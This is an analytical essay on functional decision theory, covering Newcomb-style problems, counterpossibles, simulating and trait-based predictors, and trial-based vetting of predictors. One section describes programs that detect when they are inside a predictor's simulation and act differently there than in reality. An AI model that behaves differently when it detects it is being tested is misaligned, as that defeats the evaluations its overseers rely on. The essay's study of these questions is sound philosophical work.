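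Schwarz also asks what stays the same under the supposition. Suppose the function cooperates with a twin and defects against a stranger who is sure to defect. If we imagine it defecting against the twin, does it still defect against the stranger? Unless we can hold its response to the stranger fixed, an agent may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Even for suppositions that are possible, he thinks philosophers understand only those about particular events at particular times, and a claim about what a function returns has no time or place.

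The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the difficulty by listing ways for 6288 + 1048 not to equal 7336. For example, addition might go wrong for this one pair of numbers, the plus sign might stand for subtraction, or the numeral 1048 might refer to a different number. Each would have different consequences elsewhere. The essay tentatively suggests that an agent could use Schwarz's first objection to her advantage. If everything is provable in an impossible world, she could discard any world in which she can prove that 0 equals 1, and keep the option that remains. Its author thinks this probably won't work. The proposal also seems to get the order wrong, because an FDT agent is supposed to compare her options to determine her output, and here she would need to identify the output before she could compare anything.

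Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A, which avoids the impossibility. Agents of that kind may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that should matter. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares's agents are certain that they follow FDT and hold this fixed whatever else they imagine, and he finds no explanation of why they should. In the twin dilemma, though, the agent must also settle what to hold fixed. If she supposes that she is the kind who defects, her twin also defects if she holds fixed that the two are alike, but still cooperates if she holds the twin's program fixed. Schwarz's suggestion therefore leaves open the same choice as the early and late changes.

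### Where the different code came from

Jessica Taylor makes a related proposal, "policy-dependent source code", in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. An agent who considers acting differently imagines that its source code is different. The imagined world contains no contradiction, so the agent can reason about it for as long as it likes. Taylor accepts that such a world must have a different past, in which something led the agent's programmers to write different code.

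Suppose the agent's program in fact cooperates. She thinks that if it had been a defecting program, the difference would have arisen before the copying with probability *r*, and from a fault in her copy alone with probability 1 − *r*. Her twin is sure to cooperate if she does (*q*₁ = 1), and cooperates with probability 1 − *r* if she defects (*q*₂ = 1 − *r*), so δ is *r*. With a million dollars at stake, she should cooperate if *r* is greater than one in a thousand. A causal decision theorist who counts only changes made now in effect sets *r* to zero.

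But different programmers might have made other things different too. In the discussion below Taylor's post, a commenter imagines an agent that has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A program that would go right despite this experience might be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one where going right yields 100. The agent might then go right because of what it would get in that world. Taylor agreed that this is a problem but replied that it is even stranger to imagine an unchanged optimiser picking the obviously worse option.

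A good reason to treat Casper's test as an intervention, as in the reconstruction above, is that this avoids most of the trouble. If we set the code by hand on Sunday and leave the programmers, the prizes and everything else upstream as they were, the different code gives no evidence about the rest of the world. The drawback is that someone has to choose the date of the intervention.

### Running another function instead

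FDT′, the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, is a proposal of this kind. An agent who follows it tries out a list of candidate functions in place of her actual function, *d*, and then does whatever the best candidate would do. The function *d* itself performs this search and is not on the list.

Suppose she faces her twin, who also runs *d*. When she imagines replacing her own *d* with a function that always defects, her twin still runs *d* and does whatever *d* does. Defecting therefore looks better by $1,000, as it does to a CDT agent. To keep their choices the same, she must imagine that her twin runs *d* and yet behaves as though *d* always defected. This is a counterpossible, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares found with Newcomb's predictor.

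Yudkowsky and Soares' argument works for a late change but not for an early one. Once the copier has duplicated *d*, replacing the function in one twin doesn't affect the other, and only an impossible supposition will make the other follow. But if the replacement happens on Sunday, the copier duplicates the replacement on Monday, and neither twin runs *d*. The agent doesn't have to imagine *d* behaving unusually. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor would still be predicting *d*, which is true only if the agent imagines the replacement happening after the predictor has studied her.

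They could object that an early change requires the agent to imagine that the copier didn't duplicate *d*, when by Tuesday she knows it did. It does require this, but FDT requires something similar. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an FDT agent who can see $1,000,000 in box B still takes only that box, because she considers what the predictor would have put there if her function returned "two boxes".

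A commenter on Casper's post objects to the change of code because, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, an agent only determines what her fixed algorithm returns. In the commenter's example, an agent gets $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago already implied that she would now raise her hand, and $1,000 if she keeps her hand still. By raising her hand, she determines what that earlier state implied, without changing the past or her code. This fairly describes how deliberation feels to the agent, but it doesn't explain how she should evaluate the option she won't take. She can evaluate it by supposing that her code had been changed earlier. If a designer had given her code that kept her hand still, the state of the universe a minute ago would have been different, and she would have received $1,000.

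Yudkowsky and Soares's reply still has force for twins with no common origin. Suppose two distant civilisations independently write the same program, and one copy from each plays the dilemma. A designer in one civilisation can change its program at any date without changing the other, so δ is zero and the test favours defection. If both programs follow FDT, both cooperate and each earns $1,000,000. But their reasoning still requires each of them to suppose that a fixed function returns something it does not return.

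## A predictor that runs a simulation of the agent

When a predictor obtains an agent's source code and runs it, the two definitions agree. Under the same-function definition, the prediction depends on the agent's choice because the simulation computes the agent's decision function. The prediction also depends on the choice under Casper's test if the designer replaces the code before the predictor copies it, because the replacement also changes the simulation.

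*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) presents this version of Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. The code takes a policy, here a program that returns "one box" or "two boxes", and calls it twice. The first call produces the prediction, which determines whether box B is full, and the second produces the agent's choice. Both calls run the same policy, so a one-boxing policy earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing policy earns $1,000. On this account, FDT is a search through the available policies for the one that earns the most, which is closer to Casper's question than to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

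The post represents CDT by adding a line after the second call that overwrites the agent's choice. It compares this to a cosmic ray that hits the agent's hardware at the last moment and turns one-boxing into two-boxing. If the predictor could not foresee the ray, the agent leaves with $1,001,000. The post concludes that CDT is correct if such interruptions are possible and that FDT is correct otherwise.

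This seems unfair to CDT. A causal decision theorist doesn't expect anything to interrupt her program. She imagines the interruption only to work out what her act would cause, just as Cheryl can consider eating a banana without believing that her potassium level has stopped affecting her appetite. Still, the code shows that FDT changes the policy before either call, while CDT changes the choice after both.

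### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares put the same contrast into two equations. In both, *P* is a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what she has observed, and *V* is the value of the outcome:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | do(*F*ₓ = *a*))

"Argmax" selects the option *a* that maximizes the expression after it, E stands for expected value, and "do" marks an intervention. *Act* is what the agent's body does. *F*ₓ (shorthand for a longer expression in the paper) is the output of her decision function when she has observed *x*.

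*F*ₓ is a strange variable because it stands for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless. The agent needs only a name for the result, not its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

The "do" in the second equation is a substitute. Ideally, FDT would have an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what the world would be like if that sentence were true. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph showing what would change along with *F*ₓ, and they apply the ordinary "do" to that graph. For Newcomb's problem the main part of it is:

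act ← *F*ₓ → prediction → box B

The value of the outcome depends on the act and on box B. A separate node, which has no arrow from *F*ₓ, represents whether the predictor gets it right, and its probability is 0.99. The agent evaluates one-boxing like this:

1. She sets *F*ₓ to "one box" and leaves the predictor's accuracy, and everything else that isn't downstream of *F*ₓ, as it was.
2. She follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing. The prediction becomes "one box" with probability 0.99, so box B is full with probability 0.99.
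3. She works out the value: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

She then sets *F*ₓ to "two boxes". Box B is full with probability 0.01, so the value is $11,000, by the same calculation as under EDT. This is less than the value of one-boxing, so she one-boxes.

A CDT agent sets *Act* instead, which doesn't change the probability that box B is full. If she foresees that she will two-box, she puts that probability at about 1%.

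| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who expects to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT agent | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The two agents agree about what two-boxing is worth. Their whole disagreement is about what would have happened to somebody who didn't do it.

An obvious objection is that an FDT agent who knows she will one-box should be 99% sure that the box is full, and so should take both boxes for an expected $991,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can't get this figure from her graph, because to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function returning "two boxes", and then the simulation returns it too. A causal decision theorist will repeat that the money is already there.

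If *F*ₓ has an arrow only to the act, setting *F*ₓ has the same consequences as setting the act. FDT then behaves just like CDT, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out. This is roughly what happens in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion makes people enjoy smoking, so agents with the lesion have different goals from agents without it, and therefore run a different function. In the full graph, Yudkowsky and Soares give each function its own node. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion intervenes on the function of someone who enjoys smoking, and this controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she puts the chance of that at 50%, smoking still comes out ahead, but by $500 instead of $1,000.

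The equations also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees *x* still intervenes on *Act* and updates her beliefs about everything else. An FDT agent intervenes on *F*ₓ if she sees *x* and on a different node, *F*ᵧ, if she sees *y*. The difference doesn't matter as long as the simulated agent and the real one see the same things.

### Imperfect simulations and erratic agents

Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of Newcomb's problem represents an imperfect simulation as a lower probability on the accuracy node. The table shows the effect when the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxing and two-boxing programs.

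| Accuracy | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | 0.98 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | 0.5 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | 0.001 |

Suppose a predictor's simulation works with probability *s*, and she tosses a coin when it crashes. She is then right with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so δ, which is twice her accuracy minus 1, equals *s*. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has a simulation that works half the time. At 50.05% accuracy, it works once in a thousand attempts, and the agent has no reason to prefer one program to the other. If the predictor instead always guesses "one box" when her simulation crashes, she will be more accurate about one-boxers than about two-boxers, but δ will still be *s* because that guess is the same whatever program the agent runs.

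Randomness in the agent has a different effect if it comes after her program has run. Suppose the simulation is perfect, but the agent's hand slips in a quarter of cases and she does the opposite of what her program returned. The predictor is right only 75% of the time, as in the middle row of the table. But replacing the one-boxing program with a two-boxing one always changes the prediction, so δ is 1. The one-boxing program earns $1,000,000, plus $1,000 in the quarter of cases where the agent accidentally takes both boxes, so it averages $1,000,250. The two-boxing program averages $750. The slips make the correlation between act and prediction much weaker, but someone choosing a program should care about the link between program and prediction, which is still as strong as it could be.

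*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a similar scale, using interventions on which decision theory an agent follows. At one extreme, which corresponds to a δ of 1, the theory completely determines the prediction, so the predictor expects two-boxing if the agent follows CDT and one-boxing if she follows EDT. At the other extreme, which corresponds to a δ of 0, the prediction is the same for both theories. The paper also assumes that two theories that always recommend the same act are equally likely to lead to a prediction of two-boxing. That assumption excludes predictors who reward agents for how they decide, like the one who rewards alphabetical order.

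### Where the graph comes from

All of these calculations start from a graph that somebody has already drawn. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no method for inferring this graph from observation and experiment, and they are unsure whether it can be inferred satisfactorily at all within the framework of causal graphs that their formula borrows. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill concludes that without an account of these dependencies, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

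The experiments that would supply each theory's numbers show what is missing. For EDT, an experimenter only needs to watch similar agents play and record what they choose and win. For CDT, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests a randomised trial, in which an experimenter tells similar agents which act to perform and records the results. The assignments must come from outside the system so that the predictor can't foresee them. Box B will then be full equally often for agents told to one-box and those told to two-box.

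A third experiment would measure δ. Before the predictor copies anything, the experimenter randomly assigns one-boxing programs to a thousand robots and two-boxing programs to another thousand. With a 99% accurate simulator, about 990 robots in the first group will find a full box, compared with about 10 in the second. This difference is good evidence for an arrow from program to prediction. Using several different programs of each kind would help rule out a predictor that responds to something other than the choice.

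But the experimenter has only compared robots with different functions, while FDT's graph is supposed to describe what would happen if one function had a different output. No experiment can arrange that, any more than it can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7226. When the predictor is running the agent's own code, hardly anyone would refuse to infer the counterfactual from the comparison, so MacAskill's verdict seems too harsh for this case. The verdict is harder to dismiss when the predictor has no model of the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that FDT may recommend two-boxing if the predictor merely sorts people into categories.

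### Programs that can detect the simulation

The simulation has matched the agent so far because it runs the same program on the same input. Suppose the input differs slightly, and a program can use the difference to work out whether it is running in the predictor's computer. A designer could then write a program that one-boxes there and two-boxes everywhere else. With a simulator that makes no other errors, the results are:

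| Program | Choice in the simulation | Choice in reality | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| One-box only in the simulation | One box | Two boxes | $1,001,000 |

The third program earns the most, and the predictor is always wrong about it. Choosing it eliminates the correlation, so if the designer is allowed to use it, the prediction fails Casper's test after all. Likewise, δ is 1 when we compare the first two programs but 0 when we compare the first with the third, because box B is full under both.

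The verdict therefore depends on which programs are allowed, which Casper's definition doesn't specify. In *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, the search covers only two policies, one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes. The code also passes no information to the policy on either call, so a deterministic policy could not behave differently on the second call even if the search covered more policies. These simplifications are reasonable, but they determine the verdict. If we read Casper's wording strictly and allow every program anyone could write, very few predictions will count as depending on any agent.

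The same-function definition still appears to hold, since the simulation computes the agent's decision function with a different input. But FDT's advice changes, because her action in the simulation and her action in reality are outputs of different nodes. If she knows that she is in the real game, she intervenes on the node for her real action, which has no arrow to the prediction, and she takes both boxes. So for the prediction to vary with her choice, the simulation must compute the same function and also run it on an input that she would treat in the same way as her real one.

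Suppose the program two-boxes whenever it detects some feature that suggests its surroundings are real, and one-boxes otherwise. The feature is present in reality with probability α and in the simulation with probability β. Compared with always one-boxing, the program gains $1,000 × α on average from taking the extra box and loses $1,000,000 × β from two-boxing in the simulation. It does better only if α is more than 1,000 times β, so a flicker in the lighting that is 100 times more common in the real room is not worth acting on.

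A careful predictor can try to leave no such clues. *When to take one box, when to take two* notes that an accurate simulation requires isolating the real participant from the world, in a prepared environment identical to the simulated one. Some defenders of FDT argue that an agent facing the boxes can't know whether she is the real person or the simulation, which gives her an ordinary causal reason to one-box. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes a critic who replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and since he knows he is conscious, he knows he isn't the simulation.

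The post rejects this reply, and even if the critic is right about himself, it won't get him the extra $1,000. If the simulation is accurate, it also announces that it is conscious and takes both boxes. He could profit from the difference between them only if it led them to choose differently, and an accurate simulation makes the same choice he does.

### What the predictor knew in MacAskill's Bomb case

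The clues an agent receives also matter in a puzzle that MacAskill calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor would put a bomb in the left box if the simulated agent took the right one, and would leave the left box empty if the simulated agent took it. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right" and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will face no future predictors.

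According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box, because if the agent's algorithm returned "left", it would have returned "left" in the simulation too, and there would have been no bomb. He objects that she can see the bomb and knows how to avoid it, and that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best one. Defenders of FDT answer that we should judge her policy across all the situations the predictor might have put her in, and that in nearly all of them it saves her $100.

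Casper asks which agents the error rate covers, whether the simulation matched the agent's behaviour, and what information the predictor had about her. He fills in the missing facts by supposing that the agent's code was written long ago, that the predictor understood it and simulated it faithfully, and that the agent received an unaltered copy. With code that takes the left box even when it contains a bomb, the agent then dies once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise pays nothing. Code that takes the right box on seeing a bomb almost always costs her $100. The first is cheaper on average unless the agent values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion, so Casper would install it.

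The result depends heavily on his assumptions. If the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb and no note, an agent who reads the note can be certain she is the real one. Her choice after reading it is then the output of a node with no arrow to the prediction, so FDT tells her to pay the $100. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* closes this gap by restating the puzzle so that the predictor considered what the agent would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in the left box, and the error rate also applies to this situation.

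That settles what the simulated agent saw, but not which agents the error rate covers. Someone choosing code needs to know how often the predictor is wrong about agents who would take the left box despite the bomb. If the agent values her life at $10 million, left-taking code is worth having only if the predictor is wrong about such agents less than once in 100,000 times. The stated error rate is easily low enough if even one agent in a trillion would take the left box, because even if all the predictor's errors were about these agents, the predictor would be wrong about only one in a trillion of them. But if the group contains no such agents, the error rate provides no information about them. A predictor who wrote "right" for everyone, without simulating anybody, would have a perfect record in that group, but any agent who took the left box would burn. Casper's question is serious because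 almost anyone who sees a live bomb in one box will take the other.

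## A predictor that goes by eye colour, nationality or a gene

Most real predictors beat chance without simulating anybody. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another paints the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither predictor runs or models the agent's decision function. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading, FDT therefore treats these predictions as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. Any predictor who does slightly better than chance can set up a Newcomb problem, so he concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of them. That would be a problem for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for it.

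Traditional statements of the problem leave the predictor's method open. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, in which a rich psychologist offers the agent $1,000. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he thought she would refuse the offer. She has watched him do this with 200 people, half of whom took the cash, and he was wrong about only one. He may know of a gene that predetermines her choice, or he may have studied her childhood or her answers to inkblot tests. According to CDT, she should take the $1,000 whichever method he used. FDT's advice depends on the method, so an FDT agent has to guess what it was.

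Several commenters on MacAskill's essay were happy for FDT to two-box against the nationality predictor. One of them, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, separates features that an agent can control by deciding to one-box from features she can't. Nationality is beyond her control, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. MacAskill had anticipated this answer and thinks it removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

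### Brown eyes and blue eyes

Casper's example of eye colour is a good way to check whether that is true. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people one-box and 99% of blue-eyed people two-box. A predictor looks only at eye colour, and fills box B for everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. If a designer gives an agent different code, her eyes stay the same colour, so the prediction stays the same too:

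| | One-boxing code | Two-boxing code | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-eyed agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Blue-eyed agent | $0 | $1,000 | 0 |

Two-boxing code earns $1,000 more in both rows. Casper sees nothing paradoxical or even difficult here.

But this predictor is right 99% of the time, and the people who one-box really do get rich. Here is what happens to 1,000 people, half of them with each eye colour, who choose as they normally would:

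| | One-boxers | Their average winnings | Two-boxers | Their average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-eyed | 495 | $1,000,000 | 5 | $1,001,000 |
| Blue-eyed | 5 | $0 | 495 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | 500 | $990,000 | 500 | $11,000 |

Among people with the same eye colour, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer, but one-boxers do better on average because nearly all of them have brown eyes. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The averages in the bottom row are the same as EDT's figures for Newcomb's problem, and someone who saw only that row would conclude that one-boxing pays extremely well.

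Something must have produced the link between eye colour and choice. If it was ancestry, the causal diagram is:

act ← source code ← ancestry → eye colour → prediction

As Barnett explains, a complete description of the common causes of two variables removes any correlation between them, unless the correlation comes from their shared effects. Here the agent's eye colour is enough, because it alone determines the prediction. Setting the code by hand also removes the correlation, even if nobody knows anyone's eye colour. Suppose a designer tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 people to decide which program to install. Half the one-boxers and half the two-boxers now have brown eyes, so one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers average $501,000.

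An EDT agent who knows her eye colour also takes both boxes. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that, in the nationality version, an English person who one-boxes has zero chance of getting the $1,000,000. An EDT agent one-boxes only if she doesn't know her eye colour, because her choice is then evidence about it.

This weakens MacAskill's claim about the intuition behind one-boxing. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000, and probably few people would advise her to. So the predictor's method seems to matter, at least once the agent knows it.

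MacAskill's estimate of how often FDT two-boxes also looks too high, because agents usually don't know how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose an agent facing Sobel's psychologist thinks there is a 99% chance that he relies on a fixed trait and a 1% chance that he has an accurate model of how she decides. Her δ is then about 0.01, ten times the threshold of 0.001, so she should refuse the $1,000. With a million dollars at stake, FDT recommends two-boxing only if she is nearly certain that the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides.

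### Whether other Scots would choose differently too

The same-function definition may not give a δ of exactly zero even for the nationality predictor. Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, imagines a Scottish agent who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that she and one in ten other Scots read as children. If she imagines her decision function returning "one box", perhaps she should imagine those other readers one-boxing too, which would change the predictor's statistics about Scots.

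Demski suspects that a change of 10% might not be enough to alter the prediction. That depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. If she fills the box for all Scots whenever most of them one-box, a rise from 30% to 40% changes nothing, but a rise from 45% to 55% is worth $1,000,000. If she instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, either rise increases the agent's chance of a full box by 0.1. That is worth $100,000, so the agent should one-box.

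Casper's test gives the opposite answer. Changing one Scot's code doesn't change anyone else's, so it has no noticeable effect on national statistics and δ is practically zero. But it isn't clear that the same-function definition supports one-boxing here. People who share a fairy tale don't compute the same decision function in any ordinary sense, and Demski offers no rule for how much of a function two people must share. He sympathises with MacAskill's complaint, and thinks that FDT as it stands two-boxes more often than people would like.

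### Genes, accents and designers

Eye colour has no effect on how people think, but a gene could. Imagine that nearly everyone with a certain gene grows up to be a one-boxer, and that a predictor fills box B for carriers of the gene and nobody else:

prediction ← gene → source code → act

Retraining an adult to choose differently doesn't alter her genes, so δ is zero again. Pragmatic FDT, a July 2026 variant of the theory, leads to the same conclusion. Under it, an agent looks for processes that she can show to be equivalent to her own decision process, using the ordinary methods for judging whether two programs do the same thing. If she finds none that she can profit from, she follows CDT. To treat a gene as equivalent to her decision, she would need evidence that the gene varied with what she decided. She has none, so she takes both boxes.

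The result is different if the designer edits the gene before the agent develops. Replacing the two-boxing version with the one-boxing version then changes both the agent's choice and the prediction, and δ is close to 1. So δ depends on how the designer produces a one-boxer. A designer who could both edit the gene and train the agent would give her the one-boxing gene and later train her to two-box, so that she gets $1,001,000. As long as that is possible, the prediction depends on the gene and not on the choice. But if the gene fixed every detail of how the agent decides, no training could make her choice differ from the one the gene predicts, and reading the gene would amount to reading the source code. Casper's definition presupposes a clear boundary between an agent's code and whatever produced it, which a robot has but a creature that grows from its genes may not.

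MacAskill's green box works in much the same way. If the predictor leaves box B empty for everyone who loves green, an agent who one-boxes because she doesn't care about green finds it full. An agent who loves green but resists the temptation also one-boxes, but finds it empty.

Code can also control the trait directly. If a predictor judges nationality by accent, a designer can write a program that speaks with a Scottish accent. The program earns $1,000,000 if it one-boxes and $1,001,000 if it two-boxes. With an English accent, it earns nothing if it one-boxes and $1,000 if it two-boxes. The designer's choice of code is worth $1,000,000, but all of that comes from the accent. One has to compare programs with the same accent to see this.

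A harder case for Casper's test is a predictor who never examines the agent at all. She has studied the *designer*, and she knows which program he will install:

prediction ← designer → source code → act

Setting the code by hand doesn't change the designer, so it doesn't change the prediction. δ is zero, and the test favours two-boxing code. But the predictor will foresee that a designer who reasons this way will install two-boxing code, and his robot will collect $1,000. Designers who install one-boxing code will see their robots collect $1,000,000. The designer himself faces Newcomb's problem, with a choice of programs instead of boxes, and Casper's test favours the same choice as CDT. Under the same-function definition, the prediction depends on his decision because the predictor has modelled it.

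Casper could answer that the designer is the real agent, so we should ask what would happen if the *designer's* code were different. δ is then close to 1 and the test supports one-boxing code. This seems the right way to apply Casper's definition, but it requires someone outside the story to choose the designer's code, and a predictor could study that person instead. Wherever this regress stops, the test treats the final choice as an intervention, which is how CDT treats every choice.

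### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line through a gradual series of cases. Suppose a lesion makes people one-box and also, by some physical process, puts money in box B. This is a version of the smoking lesion problem, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone looks at the lesion, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in the box. Because she is making a prediction, MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one-boxing. He finds it arbitrary that it should matter so much whether the lesion's influence passes through another person. She might also understand only some of what she was doing, or none of it, and FDT would have to specify how much understanding is enough.

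He then imagines making the lesion gradually more complicated until it works like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, a blog post defending FDT, Heighn replies that the presence of a person making predictions is irrelevant. Only subjunctive dependence matters, and the prediction of an observer who looks only at a lesion doesn't subjunctively depend on the agent's choice any more than the lesion does. Omnizoid, the opposing blogger, insists that the prediction does depend on the agent, because the observer fills the box only if the agent's brain is likely to produce one-boxing. Heighn answers in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5* that the observer examines the lesion, not the brain. If the lesion somehow revealed the agent's whole decision procedure, which Heighn considers an absurd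 assumption, the observer could run that procedure and the case would be Newcomb's problem.

MacAskill's wording allows both readings. One observer might follow a fixed rule of filling the box whenever the lesion is present, in which case changing the agent's code would make no difference. Another might work out what the lesion will do to this particular agent. If the agent had a program that two-boxed despite the lesion, she would notice and leave the box empty, so δ would be high. The two observers may act identically for every ordinary person with the lesion, but they would treat an unusual program differently, and this difference doesn't seem arbitrary.

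Demski's objection to the gradual series is that every theory of choice has points where its advice changes sharply. An agent should choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0.999, and a slight change in their values can reverse the choice. He gives the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels. As the price of the more expensive one gradually falls, the traveller should at some point switch to it.

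At that moment, though, the hotels are equally good value, so it hardly matters which one the traveller picks. But if dependence is all or nothing, one-boxing in MacAskill's example goes from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing just before the line to being worth $999,000 more just after it, assuming a perfect predictor. The comparison with hotels helps FDT only if dependence can increase gradually.

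δ can. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's code with probability *s* and otherwise goes by eye colour. Her eye-colour predictions are the same for both programs, so δ equals *s*, and one-boxing code gains $1,000,000 × *s* − $1,000:

| Chance that the predictor reads the code | δ | Gain from one-boxing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.15% | 0.0015 | $500 |
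| 50% | 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 100% | 1 | $999,000 |

The value of one-boxing never jumps. The advice still changes abruptly at 0.1%, but at that point the agent has no reason to prefer either program.

Some series will still contain a jump in δ. If a predictor's machine reads the code through a single wire, cutting that wire takes δ from 1 to 0. This is no more mysterious than a light going out when its wire is cut, because the jump comes from the way the machine works. MacAskill's objection is stronger against the same-function definition, because that definition requires us to classify every process in the series as either computing the agent's function or not, even those that compute something only roughly like it.

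Pragmatic FDT holds that the advice should change with the way the predictor works. The agent two-boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, since her nationality doesn't respond to her decision. Once Scots realise this, they should all two-box, and the predictor will still fill their boxes until she updates her statistics. The agent usually also two-boxes against a shrewd person with a good instinct for character. She one-boxes against a full simulator, but if she becomes clever enough to detect whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

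The advice to two-box when the predictor is a shrewd judge of character looks wrong for Newcomb's payoffs. If she is right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers because she can sense how they decide, δ is 0.2, and a one-boxing program is worth $199,000 more than a two-boxing one. Two-boxing makes sense only if she is responding to something like an honest face, which a two-boxer could also have.

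Pragmatic FDT can also produce a gradual change, because it weights each possible equivalence by the probability that it holds. An agent who is 0.1% confident that a perfect predictor's decision process matches hers is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, as in the table. But this probability measures her ignorance. If she knew exactly how every process in MacAskill's series worked, she would still have to decide which ones were equivalent to her own, and the change could be abrupt again.

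### Vetting a predictor

An agent can't tell from a good track record which kind of predictor she is facing. Sobel's psychologist predicted 199 out of 200 people correctly, and the eye-colour predictor would average 198. Pragmatic FDT therefore recommends using randomised trials to check whether an impressive predictor's success comes from a superficial correlation. The robot trial that would measure δ for a simulator can also test this, if the robots differ in a trait that the predictor might go by. The experimenter gives half of them brown lenses and half blue, and tosses a coin for each robot to decide which kind of code it gets. The predictor gathers information in her usual way, without learning how the coins landed. The experimenter then compares, among robots with the same lens colour, how often the predictor fills box B for each kind of code.

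The table shows how often box B would be full under a predictor that goes by eye colour and under one that reads the code with 99% accuracy.

| | Brown lenses, one-boxing code | Brown lenses, two-boxing code | Blue lenses, one-boxing code | Blue lenses, two-boxing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-colour predictor | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Code-reading predictor | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Comparing columns with the same lenses gives δ, which is 0 for the eye-colour predictor and 0.98 for the code-reader. Comparing columns with the same code shows how much the lenses affect the prediction. An experimenter who suspects that the predictor uses another trait, such as accent, can vary it in the same way.

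A trial can easily distinguish these two predictors, but showing that δ is too small to matter is much harder. Suppose a third predictor fills about half the boxes, for reasons the experimenter can't identify. With 1,000 robots running each kind of code, chance alone will often produce a difference of a few percentage points between the groups. If the trial finds no difference, δ could still be 0.02, which would make one-boxing code worth $19,000 more. The experimenter would need roughly two million robots in each group to tell a δ of 0.001 from zero. If box A held $100,000, one-boxing would be better only if δ exceeded 0.1, and a few hundred robots in each group would give a rough answer. So an agent offered Newcomb's original payoffs may reasonably one-box even after a fairly large trial has found no difference.

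Because of the coin, the trial can also miss a predictor's accuracy. A predictor who studies designers can't foresee how the coin will land, so her predictions will match the robots' choices only about half the time, and the experimenter will estimate δ at zero. She could still be right about every designer who chooses a program without a coin.

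## A predictor that has watched earlier choices

Predictors use past behaviour much more often than eye colour, and it is harder to classify. A predictor who relies on an agent's record may know nothing about how the agent decides, yet the record consists entirely of the agent's own decisions. Casper objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes predictions of this kind even though they have the same effect as predictions it covers.

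Heighn disputed this two years later, on 10 January 2022, in *Critiquing Scasper's Definition of Subjunctive Dependence*. In Heighn's example, a predictor has watched the agent play 100 Newcomb games. She fills box B for game 101 if the agent one-boxed in more than half of them. She has no model of the agent, so she and the agent don't compute the same function. But the agent used the same decision function in the earlier games as it uses now, and its earlier choices caused the prediction in the ordinary way:

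present choice ← decision function → earlier choices → record → prediction

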